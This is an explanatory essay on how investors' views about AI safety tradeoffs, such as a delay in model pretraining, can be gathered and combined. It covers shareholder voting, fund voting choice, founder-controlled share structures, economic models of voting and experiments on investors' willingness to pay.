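# How investors' preferences about AI safety can be asked for and counted: shareholder votes, fund voting programmes, founder shares and trusts

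## Who funds AI companies and what their votes can decide

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) get part of their funding from investors, who buy their shares, lend to them, or put savings into funds that hold the shares. Some investors would accept a smaller profit or a slower company if that made serious damage from an AI system less likely. Others think such damage is unlikely, or expect a cautious company to lose its place to a careless one. Investors can already express these views through votes at shareholder meetings, proposals that shareholders add to the ballot, and stewardship, the votes and private talks by which large fund managers try to influence companies. Some companies have instead given control to founders or trustees. Any scheme for consulting investors has to find out what each of them wants (elicitation) and then combine their answers into one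 result by a stated rule (aggregation).

AI companies need outside investors because they plan to spend so much. Alphabet, the parent of Google, forecast in April 2026 that it would spend between $180 billion and $190 billion a year on capital projects, the Miami Herald reported, and it later sold $10 billion of shares to Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, raised about $91.6 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, and about $26 billion more from seven technology companies. That covers only part of its plans. The company has signed commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing capacity and infrastructure over many years, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

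### Where the money comes from

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, with a claim on its profits and, usually, a vote. Anyone with a brokerage account can become a direct shareholder by buying shares in a listed company, meaning one whose shares trade on a stock exchange.

A shareholder's vote may count for little in a company with a dual-class structure, where some shares carry more votes than others with the same claim on profit. This lets the company sell stock to the public while a small group, usually the founders, keeps control. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic also has a dual-class structure. Its founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1%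 of the general vote, and the company warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. Half of the Alphabet stock that Berkshire bought has no vote. Berkshire paid $348.20 for each of those shares and $351.81 for each share with a vote, a difference of about 1%.

Millions of savers invest in AI companies indirectly, through funds. A fund pools many people's money to buy shares, and the firm that runs it is called the fund manager. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, so anyone saving in a broad US index fund has money in Alphabet, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia. The fund is the legal shareholder, so the fund manager casts the votes, as Morningstar's *Why Should I Care About Proxy Votes?* explains.

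Some fund managers now give part of that voting power back through pass-through voting, which lets a fund's investors decide how it votes the shares it holds for them. The voluntary form is called voting choice. Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, started a voting choice programme in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it covered 32 funds with nearly $4 trillion in assets and nearly 22 million eligible investors. Those who take part pick one of five voting policies, which Vanguard applies across the participating funds in their account, so they can't choose one policy for Nvidia and another for a supermarket chain. If an investor does nothing, the fund keeps the vote.

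Cloud and chip companies have a different reason to invest, because they also sell to the AI developers they partly own. Zinner reports that after Anthropic's offering, Amazon held 14.6% of its stock and Google 13.4%, in a class without a vote on general matters. Any influence these partners have therefore comes mainly from contracts. The chip maker AMD, for instance, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached set milestones. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) examined the contracts that Anthropic filed with its regulator and found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, committed $42 billion in loans to cover the rent on that equipment, and Anthropic can never draw the loans as cash.

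A developer that installed chips more slowly, or sold less, could wait longer for some of this money. This creates pressure to move quickly that shareholders do not vote on. Outsiders cannot tell how strong the pressure is because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets before publishing the contracts. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to press the company.

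Private investors bargain too. Before a company lists on a stock exchange, it raises money from investors it selects. Anthropic's private round of May 2026 raised $65 billion. Its backers included the US fund manager T. Rowe Price, the Singaporean state investor Temasek, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, according to GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Such investors commonly sign an investors' rights agreement, a contract that may promise them regular financial information or help in selling their shares later. Rijo found one among Anthropic's filings. Someone who buys a single share on the exchange gets no such contract.

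### What shareholders vote on

Companies hold an annual meeting of their shareholders. Its immediate purpose is to elect the board of directors, who oversee the company's managers on the shareholders' behalf, according to *Reason for an Annual Meeting?* by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that recommends to institutions how to vote their shares. Few shareholders attend in person. Instead, they vote by proxy, authorising someone at the meeting to vote as they instruct. Nearly every US state wrote this right into law between 1870 and 1900 because large companies by then had owners scattered across the country, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains.

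Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting*, a text for law students, lists ways in which the phrase "shareholder democracy" is misleading. By default, each share carries one vote, so a person with a thousand shares has a thousand votes. The right to vote belongs to whoever held the shares on a "record date", ten to sixty days before the meeting. Someone who sells their shares after that date can still vote, despite no longer having a stake in the company.

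Shareholders elect directors, and a merger or a change to the charter (the company's founding document) typically needs their approval. These votes bind the company, but others are only advisory. For example, US law requires most public companies to let shareholders vote on top executives' pay at least every three years. The company only has to disclose how it took the result into account, according to *Say-on-pay Vote*, in the investor glossary of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market.

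Shareholders can also put their own items, called shareholder proposals, on a company's ballot. Rule 14a-8, a US rule, requires companies to print qualifying proposals in their own voting materials. The SEC concluded that state law generally does not let shareholders order a company to take a particular action, so almost all proposals are requests. The exceptions are amendments to a company's bylaws, its internal rules of procedure.

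This list does not include when to train an AI model, how long to test it or whether to release it. State law puts the board in charge of running a company, and the board delegates daily decisions to executives. The Congressional Research Service notes that shareholders may be considered the owners but "do not manage" the business. Lawyers defend this arrangement on the grounds that thousands of scattered shareholders could not run a company by voting. The drawback is that managers may follow their own interests when these differ from the shareholders'. In one textbook example, a manager takes fewer risks than shareholders with many other holdings would like, whereas investors who worry about AI tend to complain that managers take too many.

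Some AI companies have changed what their directors must consider without much changing what shareholders vote on. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, with the stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that this duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. This legal form gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit in a particular decision, but it does not give shareholders a vote on whether they should.

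### A delay in training, and three reasons to care about it

A safety tradeoff is a choice in which a company gives up money, speed or capability to lower a risk from its AI systems. Anthropic made one in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage.

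Management took this decision, and company law did not require a shareholder vote on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to buyers, and had warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress and affect revenue growth.

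A share price cannot show how much return, if any, shareholders would give up for a safer model, because it reflects what traders think a company is worth after all the day's news. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the market's opening after Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. But the prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month at least eleven days earlier. Amodei's essay also announced the transfer of more than 100 staff to safety and security work and set out a programme for regulation, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated over the weekend.

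Shareholders may support or oppose such a delay for different reasons. The most obvious reason is the value of their shares. A delay can lose a company customers and its lead over rivals, but it can also prevent a theft or an accident that would do the company far more damage. An investor who cares only about the share price may therefore still favour caution.

An investor may also care about how an AI company's decisions affect the rest of their portfolio. Suppose, with invented figures, that an index fund has 5% of its money in an AI company and 95% in other companies. Delaying a dangerous system lowers the AI company's value by 2%, which costs the fund 0.1%. If the delay also spares the other companies an expected loss of 0.2%, say from cyberattacks, the fund gains 0.19%, for a net gain of 0.09%. Someone who owns only the AI company loses 2%. Delay could instead leave the fund worse off,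 because it also owns chip makers and cloud companies that earn more when AI developers hurry. The benefit of delay also shrinks if a rival builds the dangerous system anyway.

Shareholders have also long raised concerns about harm to people, whether or not that harm affects their returns. In 1951 the SEC's staff let the Greyhound bus company omit from its ballot a shareholder's recommendation that it consider ending racially segregated seating in the southern United States. Around 1970 a group of shareholders asked Dow Chemical to stop making napalm, then used as a weapon in Vietnam, and the dispute over whether Dow had to print the request reached a federal appeals court. The Congressional Research Service, which recounts both cases, quotes a description of the Greyhound case as "a mixed question of corporate policy and social policy". A request to hold back an AI model would fit that description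 well.

A vote does not record which of these reasons moved the voter, and the menus of voting policies offered to investors favour the first. Vanguard's own fund policy aims at the highest long-term returns for shareholders. Another option on its menu, from the proxy adviser Egan-Jones, rejects environmental, social or political proposals unless they contribute directly to the company's revenue. A saver worried about harm to strangers can pick the environmental, social and governance (ESG) policy, but Vanguard describes even that as based on the belief that more disclosure could reduce risks to the company and open up opportunities for it.

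### Five questions to ask of any mechanism

If investors had a say on a delay like Anthropic's, through a ballot, a survey or a fund's menu, the usefulness of the result would depend on five questions.

1. Whom does the mechanism ask? An annual meeting reaches whoever held voting shares on the record date. For shares in an index fund that means the fund manager, except where savers have chosen a policy, and in a workplace retirement plan the plan's sponsor may do the choosing for them.

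2. What question does it put? The election of a director rolls strategy, pay and safety into one verdict on one person. A fund's menu asks for a general attitude to voting. Neither asks whether six weeks of delay is worth its cost, and an investor could easily support a proposal for a safety report and still oppose the delay.

3. How does it weight the answers? One vote per share gives most weight to the people with most money in the company, and founder shares break even that link. The rule can also cancel an answer. Vanguard's "mirror" policy splits a saver's votes in roughly the same proportions as those of other shareholders, so anyone who picks it leaves the outcome almost exactly where it was.

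4. Whom does it leave out? Holders of non-voting stock have no say on general matters, and a saver who never hears of voting choice has none in practice. People who own no shares at all have no place in any of these arrangements, though an accident with an AI system could harm them as much as any shareholder.

5. What follows from the result? If shareholders vote down a merger that needs their approval, it does not happen. If most of them back a request for a slower release, the board may thank them and release the model on the date it had planned.

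## Economic theory: when a vote among investors gives investors what they want

Shareholders need to be asked about a safety tradeoff only if some of them want more than a higher share price. Otherwise, managers could estimate which choice raised the price and take it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that shareholders do want more. They start from a 1970 article by Milton Friedman, who wrote that executives should run a company as its owners wish, and that the owners will generally wish to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales agree that the owners' wishes should decide, but deny that those wishes are only about making money. A person who pays extra for an electric car to cut pollution may well want a company they partly own to give up some profit for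 the same purpose.

### Harm that a dividend cannot undo

Friedman's followers reply that the company should earn the money and let shareholders spend it on the causes they choose. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, since shareholders can give a $1 million dividend to flood relief just as the company could. The argument fails when the same act produces the profit and the harm, and nobody outside the company can reverse the harm as cheaply. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, the ammunition holders that gunmen have used in mass killings. A shareholder who gives the extra profit to a gun-control campaign may achieve less than Walmart would by not selling the magazines. Friedman's rule also holds if governments already make companies bear the cost of the harm they do, but Hart and Zingales doubt that politics works well enough for that.

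In their model, a company chooses between a "clean" and a "dirty" action. Suppose the clean action earns $100 and harms nobody, while the dirty one earns $150 but does $60 of damage to other people. The clean action is better for society, because the dirty one yields only $90 after subtracting the damage. Each shareholder gives the damage, scaled to their stake, a weight from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as their own money). A shareholder votes for the clean action if $100 is more than $150 minus their weight times $60, which requires a weight above five sixths. A majority chooses the clean action if the median shareholder, the one in the middle when ranked by weight, is above that threshold. If the damage were only $40, even a shareholder with a weight of 1 would vote for the dirty action.

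Share prices alone will not reflect these weights. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for choices they take part in, so an investor who would vote against the dirty action may still pay full price for shares in a dirty company. A bidder who cares only about money can therefore buy the clean company for a little over $100, switch it to the dirty action and own a company worth $150. Small shareholders will sell, because no single sale decides whether the bid succeeds. A bidder who cared about the damage would have to pay $150 for the dirty company and would lose $50 by cleaning it up. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". US courts and company defences have made such hostile bids much harder, but a vote avoids the problem because it can move a company towards the clean action as well as the dirty one.

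They would let shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy, perhaps once the holders of 5% of the shares support a proposal. People without time to vote could buy an index fund that commits to one position on an issue. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) they point out that shareholders already push companies towards environmental and social actions that may lower the share price, which is hard to explain if shareholders care only about the price.

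Only some AI safety measures meet the condition. A gift to a university's safety research is like flood relief, since shareholders could pay for it out of their dividends. But no outsider can buy a delay in training or release, or better protection of the company's model against theft. A shareholder who earns more from an early release cannot use the money to recall a stolen model or revive people killed in an accident. The case for a vote is therefore strongest where the damage would be large and irreversible, and weak for harms that a refund or an insurance payment would put right.

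When a company has competitors, only the damage that its own choice prevents should count. Suppose that a rival would do $45 of the $60 of damage anyway. The clean action then prevents only $15 of damage at a cost of $50, and no shareholder in the model would vote for it. Hart and Zingales recognise this problem in a market with two companies, where the careful one may lose its customers to a dirtier rival, but they don't solve it. In a market with many competitors, however, they find that strong price competition shrinks the extra profit from the dirty action, so shareholders give up less by refusing it.

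Their argument for voting also assumes that the questions are matters of taste. They call whether a shop should sell high-capacity magazines a question of "individual preference, not of managerial expertise". Judging the value of a six-week delay takes a lot of expertise, because a voter has to estimate how likely a theft or an accident is and how much six weeks would help.

### Owners of the whole market

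Investors who also own the companies that an accident would hurt have a selfish reason for caution, as the invented index fund in the previous section does. They gain from a delay if the benefit to those companies, as a percentage of their value, exceeds the AI company's percentage loss multiplied by the ratio of the AI holding to the other holdings. For the index fund, that ratio is 5 to 95. With a 2% loss on its AI company, the fund would break even if the delay spared its other holdings a loss of about 0.105%, roughly half the benefit assumed earlier.

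Hart and Zingales discuss this diversified-owner argument only briefly, but they give a serious warning. Managers who serve investors with a stake in every company may avoid some damaging conflicts between firms, but they may also stop competing on price, and could do so without any agreement that a competition regulator could find. An index fund might favour a slower AI race because it makes a disaster less likely, or because two companies that stop racing can both charge more. An observer could not tell from a vote for delay which reason the fund had.

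AI shares may also serve as insurance. In the model of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a sudden AI breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so that household consumes 25% less. Meanwhile, AI companies grow from 15% of the economy to 32%. Households pay more for AI shares because these rise when households lose out. If the chance of a breakthrough is 0.5% a year and there is no risk of human extinction, AI shares sell for about 15.5 times their yearly dividend, against about 11 times for other shares. An investor who holds AI shares for this reason has cause to resist a delay that would let a rival outside their portfolio make the breakthrough instead. They would have less reason to resist an industry-wide delay, because it would postpone the loss as well as the payout.

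The insurance is worth less if the breakthrough might kill everyone, because no investor would then be alive to receive the payout. The diversified-owner argument is also incomplete when extinction is possible, because it includes only portfolio losses and leaves out the value of the investor's own life.

### What a lower risk of catastrophe is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has estimated how much spending to reduce AI risk is justified. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per head. The latest version of his work, the book chapter *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), concludes that spending at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year on reducing catastrophic AI risk is justified in most of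 the cases it considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in Jones's draft of January 2025. A person divides income between consumption and spending that lowers a single risk of extinction some years away. At the best split, the share of income spent on safety, divided by the share consumed, equals the product of three numbers:

- how strongly the risk responds to spending (Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious figure, meaning that 1% more spending cuts the risk by a hundredth of 1%)
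- the size of the risk (1%)
- the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption (about 180)

The product is 1.8%. The full model, which assumes that spending can remove half of the risk and that the danger is ten years away, gives 15.8% of GDP, or 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions and got an average slightly above 8%. In about a third of them, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending did not work.

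These calculations are for a whole society and do not translate directly into a vote at one company. Suppose a saver has $1,000 in an AI developer and a delay would lower its value by 2%, or $20. If the delay also cut the saver's own risk of dying by one in 100,000, that cut would be worth $100 at $10 million a life, so the saver would gain from the delay. Someone with $1 million in the same company would lose $20,000 and would need a cut of one in 500 to break even, unless they put a higher value on their life. With one vote per share, the second investor has a thousand times as many votes. Both would also be better off if the shareholders of some other company paid for the caution. Jones describes the laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because its own restraint would change little.

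Some people would pay to avoid a delay. Jones's earlier work, which the draft summarises, asked what risk of killing everyone would be acceptable if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives the more exact condition that either the growth comes with large gains in life expectancy, or extra wealth keeps adding to people's satisfaction with little of the usual falling-off. A seriously ill investor who hopes for an AI-designed treatment could reasonably put a negative value on a six-week delay for caution.

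Fear does not necessarily make people willing to pay for safety, either. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that a risk of human extinction makes people more impatient, because every future benefit becomes less certain, and that a greater threat therefore weakens the incentive to invest in avoiding it. In Jones's model, a greater risk instead raises the best level of spending, because the danger comes once and money can reduce it. Surveys could help show which model better describes real investors. A vote on delay would not separate fearful investors who would pay to reduce the risk from those who have given up.

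### A delay that the majority rejects

Even if investors know exactly what a delay is worth to them, a majority vote can reject one that is worth more to them in total than it costs. Suppose nine people own one share each in an AI company, and a delay would cost 1 per share. Six of them would give up at most 0.5 each for the added safety, and the other three would give up 4 each. The delay loses by six to three, although those three alone would give up 12 for it and its total cost is 9.

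The nine together would give up 15 for the delay (six times 0.5, plus three times 4), and it would cost them only 9. It would leave each of the six worse off by 0.5 and each of the three better off by 3, a net gain of 6. The vote fails to deliver this gain because it counts people and ignores how much each one cares. Its result depends on the median holder, who would give up 0.5, while the group's total gain depends on the average, which is 1.67.

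A majority can also approve a delay that costs shareholders more than it is worth to them. If six holders would each give up 1.2 for the delay and the other three would give up nothing, it passes by six to three, although it costs 9 in total and is worth only 7.2. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, maximising market value might be the best rule available, though they want to see evidence before accepting this.

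In the original example, the three could pay the six to agree. They would need to pay a little more than 3 in total and would still gain almost 6. Nine people in a room might manage this, but millions of shareholders could not, because each would be tempted to overstate their objection to get a larger payment.

### Buying votes at a rising price

The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl have proposed quadratic voting as a way to measure how much people care, including in company votes. Each person may buy as many votes as they like, and the total price rises with the square of the number, so two votes cost four times as much as one and three cost nine times as much. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so voters stop buying when the next one costs more than it is worth to them. Someone who cares six times as much about the result therefore buys six times as many votes.

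In the example, suppose that buying votes costs 0.1 times the square of the number bought, and that each holder believes every extra vote raises their side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, with part of a vote raising it proportionally. The delay now wins by nine votes to three.

| | The six opponents | The three supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Most that each would give up for the delay | 0.5 | 4 |
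| Each one's gain or loss if it happens | −0.5 | +3 |
| Votes in an ordinary ballot | 6 against | 3 for |
| Votes that each buys | 0.5 | 3 |
| What each pays | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| Votes in the quadratic ballot | 3 against | 9 for |

The holders pay 2.85 in total. If this money goes back to the nine in equal parts, and nobody takes the refund into account when buying, each opponent's loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.21.

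The scheme has several weaknesses, and a severe one for a listed company is that investors can gain votes by splitting their shares among accounts. If each of the six opponents spread their shares over four brokerage accounts and bought half a vote through each, together they would cast 12 votes and defeat the delay. To prevent this, the organiser would have to know which accounts belong to the same person, but brokers and funds often hold a large company's shares under names other than the investor's.

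The result also depends on what voters believe about their own influence. Among millions of holders, one more vote would almost never change the outcome, so most people would buy almost no votes, and those who overrated their influence would decide the result. Votes that cost money also favour the rich, who can pay more to avoid the same harm. An investor with a larger stake in a rival AI company could buy votes for a delay because the delay would help the rival.

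How strongly voters feel also does not show whether they are right. Quadratic voting would give the three supporters nine votes whether they were willing to give up 4 because they understood the danger or because they had misread a news story.

### Savers who may vote or leave it to the fund

The most detailed theory of voting choice, Malenko and Malenko's *Voting Choice* (2023), centres on knowledge. It compares voting choice with full delegation, in which the manager casts every vote, and with mandatory pass-through voting, in which every investor has to vote. The INDEX Act, a bill before the US Congress, would largely require mandatory pass-through voting for index funds.

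A fund owns a whole company on behalf of an odd number of investors with one share each, and a proposal passes if a majority of the shares support it. The proposal has a common value, which is the same for everyone. If it passes, it adds 1 to the value of each share or takes 1 away, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. Each investor also receives a private value if it passes, which can be positive or negative and averages zero across all investors. Applied to a delay in AI training, the common value would be the delay's effect on the company's worth, through lost sales or prevented thefts, and the private value would reflect how much more or less an investor cares about the delay's other effects than the average investor does.

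The fund manager receives a signal about the common value that is right with probability *p*, between a half (a coin toss) and 1 (certainty). The manager wants what is best for the investors as a group but cannot see their private values. In the main version of the model, the investors have no information of their own.

An investor's decision matters only when the other votes are evenly split. Suppose the investor leans in favour, with a private value of *x*. Voting yes then gives the investor *x* on average, because the common value is as likely to be good as bad. If the investor delegates, the manager votes yes half of the time, and in those cases the common value averages 2*p* − 1, so delegating gives the investor half of (2*p* − 1 + *x*) on average. Delegating is better when *x* is below 2*p* − 1, and the same reasoning applies to investors who lean against. If the manager is right 75%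 of the time, investors with private values between −0.5 and 0.5 delegate, and those with stronger views vote directly.

Investors consider only their own benefit when deciding whether to delegate their votes to the manager. Malenko and Malenko separate the consequences into two effects. One is the information effect, in which a delegated vote brings the manager's knowledge into the result and all investors gain. Because each investor counts only their own share of that gain, this effect leads them to delegate too little.

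The preference effect works against the other investors. In an example with three investors, the manager is right 75% of the time. The first investor leans against the proposal and is unsure whether to delegate, the second strongly opposes it and votes no, and the third has mild views and has already delegated. The manager's signal favours the proposal, so it fails by two to one if the first investor votes no and passes by two to one if they delegate. Delegating gives the second and third investors an expected gain of 0.5 each through better information, but it also overrides the second investor's opposition. If the second investor's private value is −1.2, these two lose 0.2 between them, and if it is −0.7, they gain 0.3. This conflict is typical of close votes. The manager casts all the delegated votes on one side, so the vote can be close only if most direct voters are on the other side,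 and an extra delegated vote hurts them.

Malenko and Malenko illustrate the balance with five investors and two populations. In one population, 60% of people have private values between −0.5 and 0.5. In the other, only 30% do, and the rest hold stronger views. The table shows the average benefit per share. The figures for full delegation and voting choice with a manager who is right 75% of the time come from their paper, and the others follow from the same formula.

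| Manager and investors | Full delegation | Voting choice | Mandatory voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager right 75% of the time, 60% of investors moderate | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.103 |
| Manager right 75% of the time, 30% of investors moderate | 0.250 | 0.241 | 0.145 |
| Manager right 55% of the time, 60% of investors moderate | 0.050 | 0.110 | 0.103 |

Choice does slightly better than full delegation in the moderate population and worse in the divided one, even though it was offered to give people with different views a say. When more people have strong views, fewer delegate, so the result draws less on what the manager knows.

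The outcome changes again if the people with strong views care more and the moderates stay as they are. When 60% of investors are moderate and the manager is right 75% of the time, choice beats full delegation once the private values of the other 40% average more than about 0.94 times the size of the gain or loss on the share. Above about 4.4 times, mandatory voting is the best of the three, because the preference effect dominates and too many moderates delegate when given the choice.

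The last row of the table may be the most relevant to AI. A stewardship team that reviews proposals at thousands of companies may have little idea whether a six-week delay would prevent a theft. If its judgement is right only 55% of the time, full delegation does worst and voting choice more than doubles the benefit. The case for leaving such votes to fund managers therefore depends on whether they know more about AI than their investors do.

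If investors all want the same thing and differ only in what they know, letting them choose whether to vote or delegate is at least as good as either alternative, because those with useful knowledge vote and the rest delegate. Mandatory voting does badly here because it forces uninformed investors to vote.

This result weakens if information costs money. A manager who casts fewer votes has less reason to study the proposals, which gives investors less reason to delegate. Eventually nobody may delegate and the manager can stop doing research, even when everyone would have been better off leaving the research and voting to the manager. The outcome can be good if investors can study proposals cheaply, or if hedge funds and other well-informed shareholders own much of the company. Smaller voters then have more reason to do their own research once the large fund no longer settles every vote.

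Malenko and Malenko also consider a biased fund manager. When all investors delegate their votes, the manager answers to a representative group of them, which restrains the bias. Under voting choice, investors who disagree stop delegating their votes to the manager, who then follows the bias further. A fund might still offer choice just to stop dissatisfied customers from withdrawing their money.

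A poll has these problems too. Malenko and Malenko note that investors have reason to exaggerate if a fund asks them how strongly they feel before it votes. The same could happen in any consultation whose result binds someone, including the investor assemblies discussed in the next section.

### When investors disagree sharply

The manager in *ESG Choice with Polarized Investors* (Persico and Ravina, 2025) has a more commercial motive than Malenko and Malenko's, who tries to serve the investors. In this model, some investors value environmental and social measures highly ("activists") and others do not ("skeptics"). A large fund earns fees from both groups, so it wants the companies it holds to take a position that neither group dislikes too much. That position lies between the two groups' ideals and depends on how much money each group has to invest.

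If the investors voted directly, whichever group owned most of the shares would get exactly what it wanted. Suppose holders of 55% of an AI company want no delay before a release and holders of 45% want six months. A direct vote would produce no delay, while a large fund that weighted the two groups by their holdings would push for a delay of 2.7 months. Persico and Ravina do not claim that the compromise is better for investors, and their model leaves out differences in knowledge.

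Who owns a company's shares may depend on what investors expect the company to do. If they expect it to be cautious, those who favour caution buy more shares and then vote for caution. If they expect it to move fast, those who favour caution buy fewer shares and the vote goes the other way. When the groups favouring caution and speed are roughly equal in size, either expectation can fulfil itself, so the vote mostly confirms what investors already expected.

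Few individual savers have so far used voting choice. Persico and Ravina think the menus don't interest savers because the options are abstract statements of values. They suggest letting savers hand their votes to a person or organisation they trust, such as a politician, a union leader or a fund manager, who would campaign for those votes as political candidates do. They expect this to raise participation but concede that it would leave company policy just as polarised.

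### Why voting records do not show what a fund wants

How funds have voted can be a misleading guide to what they or their customers prefer. *Information and Preferences in Shareholder Voting* (Barry, Pinnington and Zhao, 2025) shows why. In its data, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, supported between 90% and 95% of management proposals, against 82% for small shareholders. This gap alone does not show that the big funds are biased towards management.

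The alternative explanation is strategic voting, in which a shareholder considers what the others must have learned if their own vote decides the result. For example, if a proposal needs half of all votes, a fund with 20% of the shares decides the result only if between 37.5% and 62.5% of the other shares support it. If the public information is mildly favourable but the other shareholders are still that evenly divided, many of them must have learned something bad. A fund whose own research is neutral should therefore rate the proposal lower than the public information and its research suggest. In one of the paper's worked cases, the fund's estimate of the proposal's quality falls from slightly positive (0.04) to clearly negative (−0.40), on a scale where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation better. If the public information is mildly unfavourable, the same reasoning makes the fund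 more willing to vote yes.

A fund that favours management can therefore vote against it more often than a neutral fund, and a neutral fund can appear to favour management. This effect weakens when everyone relies on the same source, such as a proxy adviser, because other people's votes then reflect little that the fund does not already know.

Barry and colleagues estimated these influences together from votes on executives' pay, using the recommendations of ISS, a large proxy adviser, as a measure of public information. After the adjustment, Vanguard and BlackRock were statistically indistinguishable from small shareholders in how much they favoured management, and State Street was slightly more favourable. The estimates assume that shareholders reason about when their vote would be decisive, which a busy stewardship team may not do. The method also relies on many similar votes, and shareholder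 proposals about AI are too few and too varied for it. A fund's vote against one could therefore reflect its view of AI risk, its view of the wording, or its guess about what the other shareholders know.

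## Surveys, experiments and assemblies: what investors say they would give up

A fund's voting record reflects both its preferences and its information. An experimenter can separate the two by controlling what each investor is told and what each decision costs. The experiments that do this most carefully concern carbon emissions, charity and pension policy, not AI. They show how people trade their own money against harm to others, but any conclusion drawn from them about AI safety tradeoffs is an inference.

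### Accepting a lower return

Riedl and Smeets (2017), in *Why Do Investors Hold Socially Responsible Mutual Funds?*, linked records of people's actual fund holdings to a survey and to experiments played for money. In one experiment, a trust game, one player sends money to another, the amount grows on the way, and the receiver decides how much to send back. The receiver doesn't have to return anything, so the amount returned measures how much they care about treating others fairly. This concern helped to explain who owned a socially responsible fund, and so did a wish to be seen as responsible. Financial motives mattered less. The owners expected these funds to earn less than ordinary ones, and they paid higher fees. Social preferences also played an important role among small investors in all five European countries covered by *Are preferences for sustainable investments universal* (2022).

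People who pick such a fund may be unusual, and they choose only for themselves. In *Get Real!*, Bauer, Ruof and Smeets studied a choice that applied to everyone in a fund. Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, the pension fund for Dutch retail workers, managed €20.8 billion in 2018, and it can cut pensions if its investments do badly. Its board promised to carry out the result of a vote on whether to put more pressure on companies that fell short on certain United Nations development goals. Of the 1,669 members who took part, 67.9% voted for more pressure, 10.8% voted against it and 21.2% had no opinion. Even among those who expected more pressure to lower returns, 58% were in favour. The fund kept its promise and held talks with 568 companies in 2019, up from 394 the year before.

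This is better evidence than an ordinary survey because the members' own pensions were at stake. But a yes-or-no vote shows only that a majority would accept some loss, not how large a loss. The members were also deciding whether to expand an existing policy, which is easier to support than starting one. When 3,186 members learned in 2020 how the fund had carried out the decision, 56.5% supported the extra pressure on companies.

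### Ten times the benefit for almost the same price

In *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2022), Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues offered experienced Dutch investors two funds with the same risk and past return, one of which also saved carbon dioxide. For about half of the 196 investors in the final sample, the saving was 0.5 tonnes for every €1,000 invested, and for the rest it was 5 tonnes. Each investor chose between the funds seven times at different fees, which revealed the largest extra fee they would pay for the greener one.

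The researchers then drew ten investors at random and invested €1,000 for each, to be paid out a year later. They set the fee at random, so no investor could gain by misstating the highest fee they would accept. The researchers also paid for real carbon savings.

Investors offered the small saving would pay an extra €42.49 on average, and those offered the large one €48.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Per tonne, the first group would pay about €81 and the second about €8. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because 95% of the investors could recall the exact saving afterwards. Investors did respond to size in a separate test that concerned their own money. They would pay an extra fee of €12.82 for a fund whose past yearly return was half a percentage point better, and €121.22 for one whose return was five points better.

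A group of wealthy investors who specialised in this kind of investing was just as insensitive to the size of the saving. Other investors, who saw a small and a large saving side by side, would pay only 28% more for the large one, although it was ten times larger. Heeb and colleagues conclude that people pay for the good feeling of choosing the greener option, and that this feeling depends little on how much good the option does.

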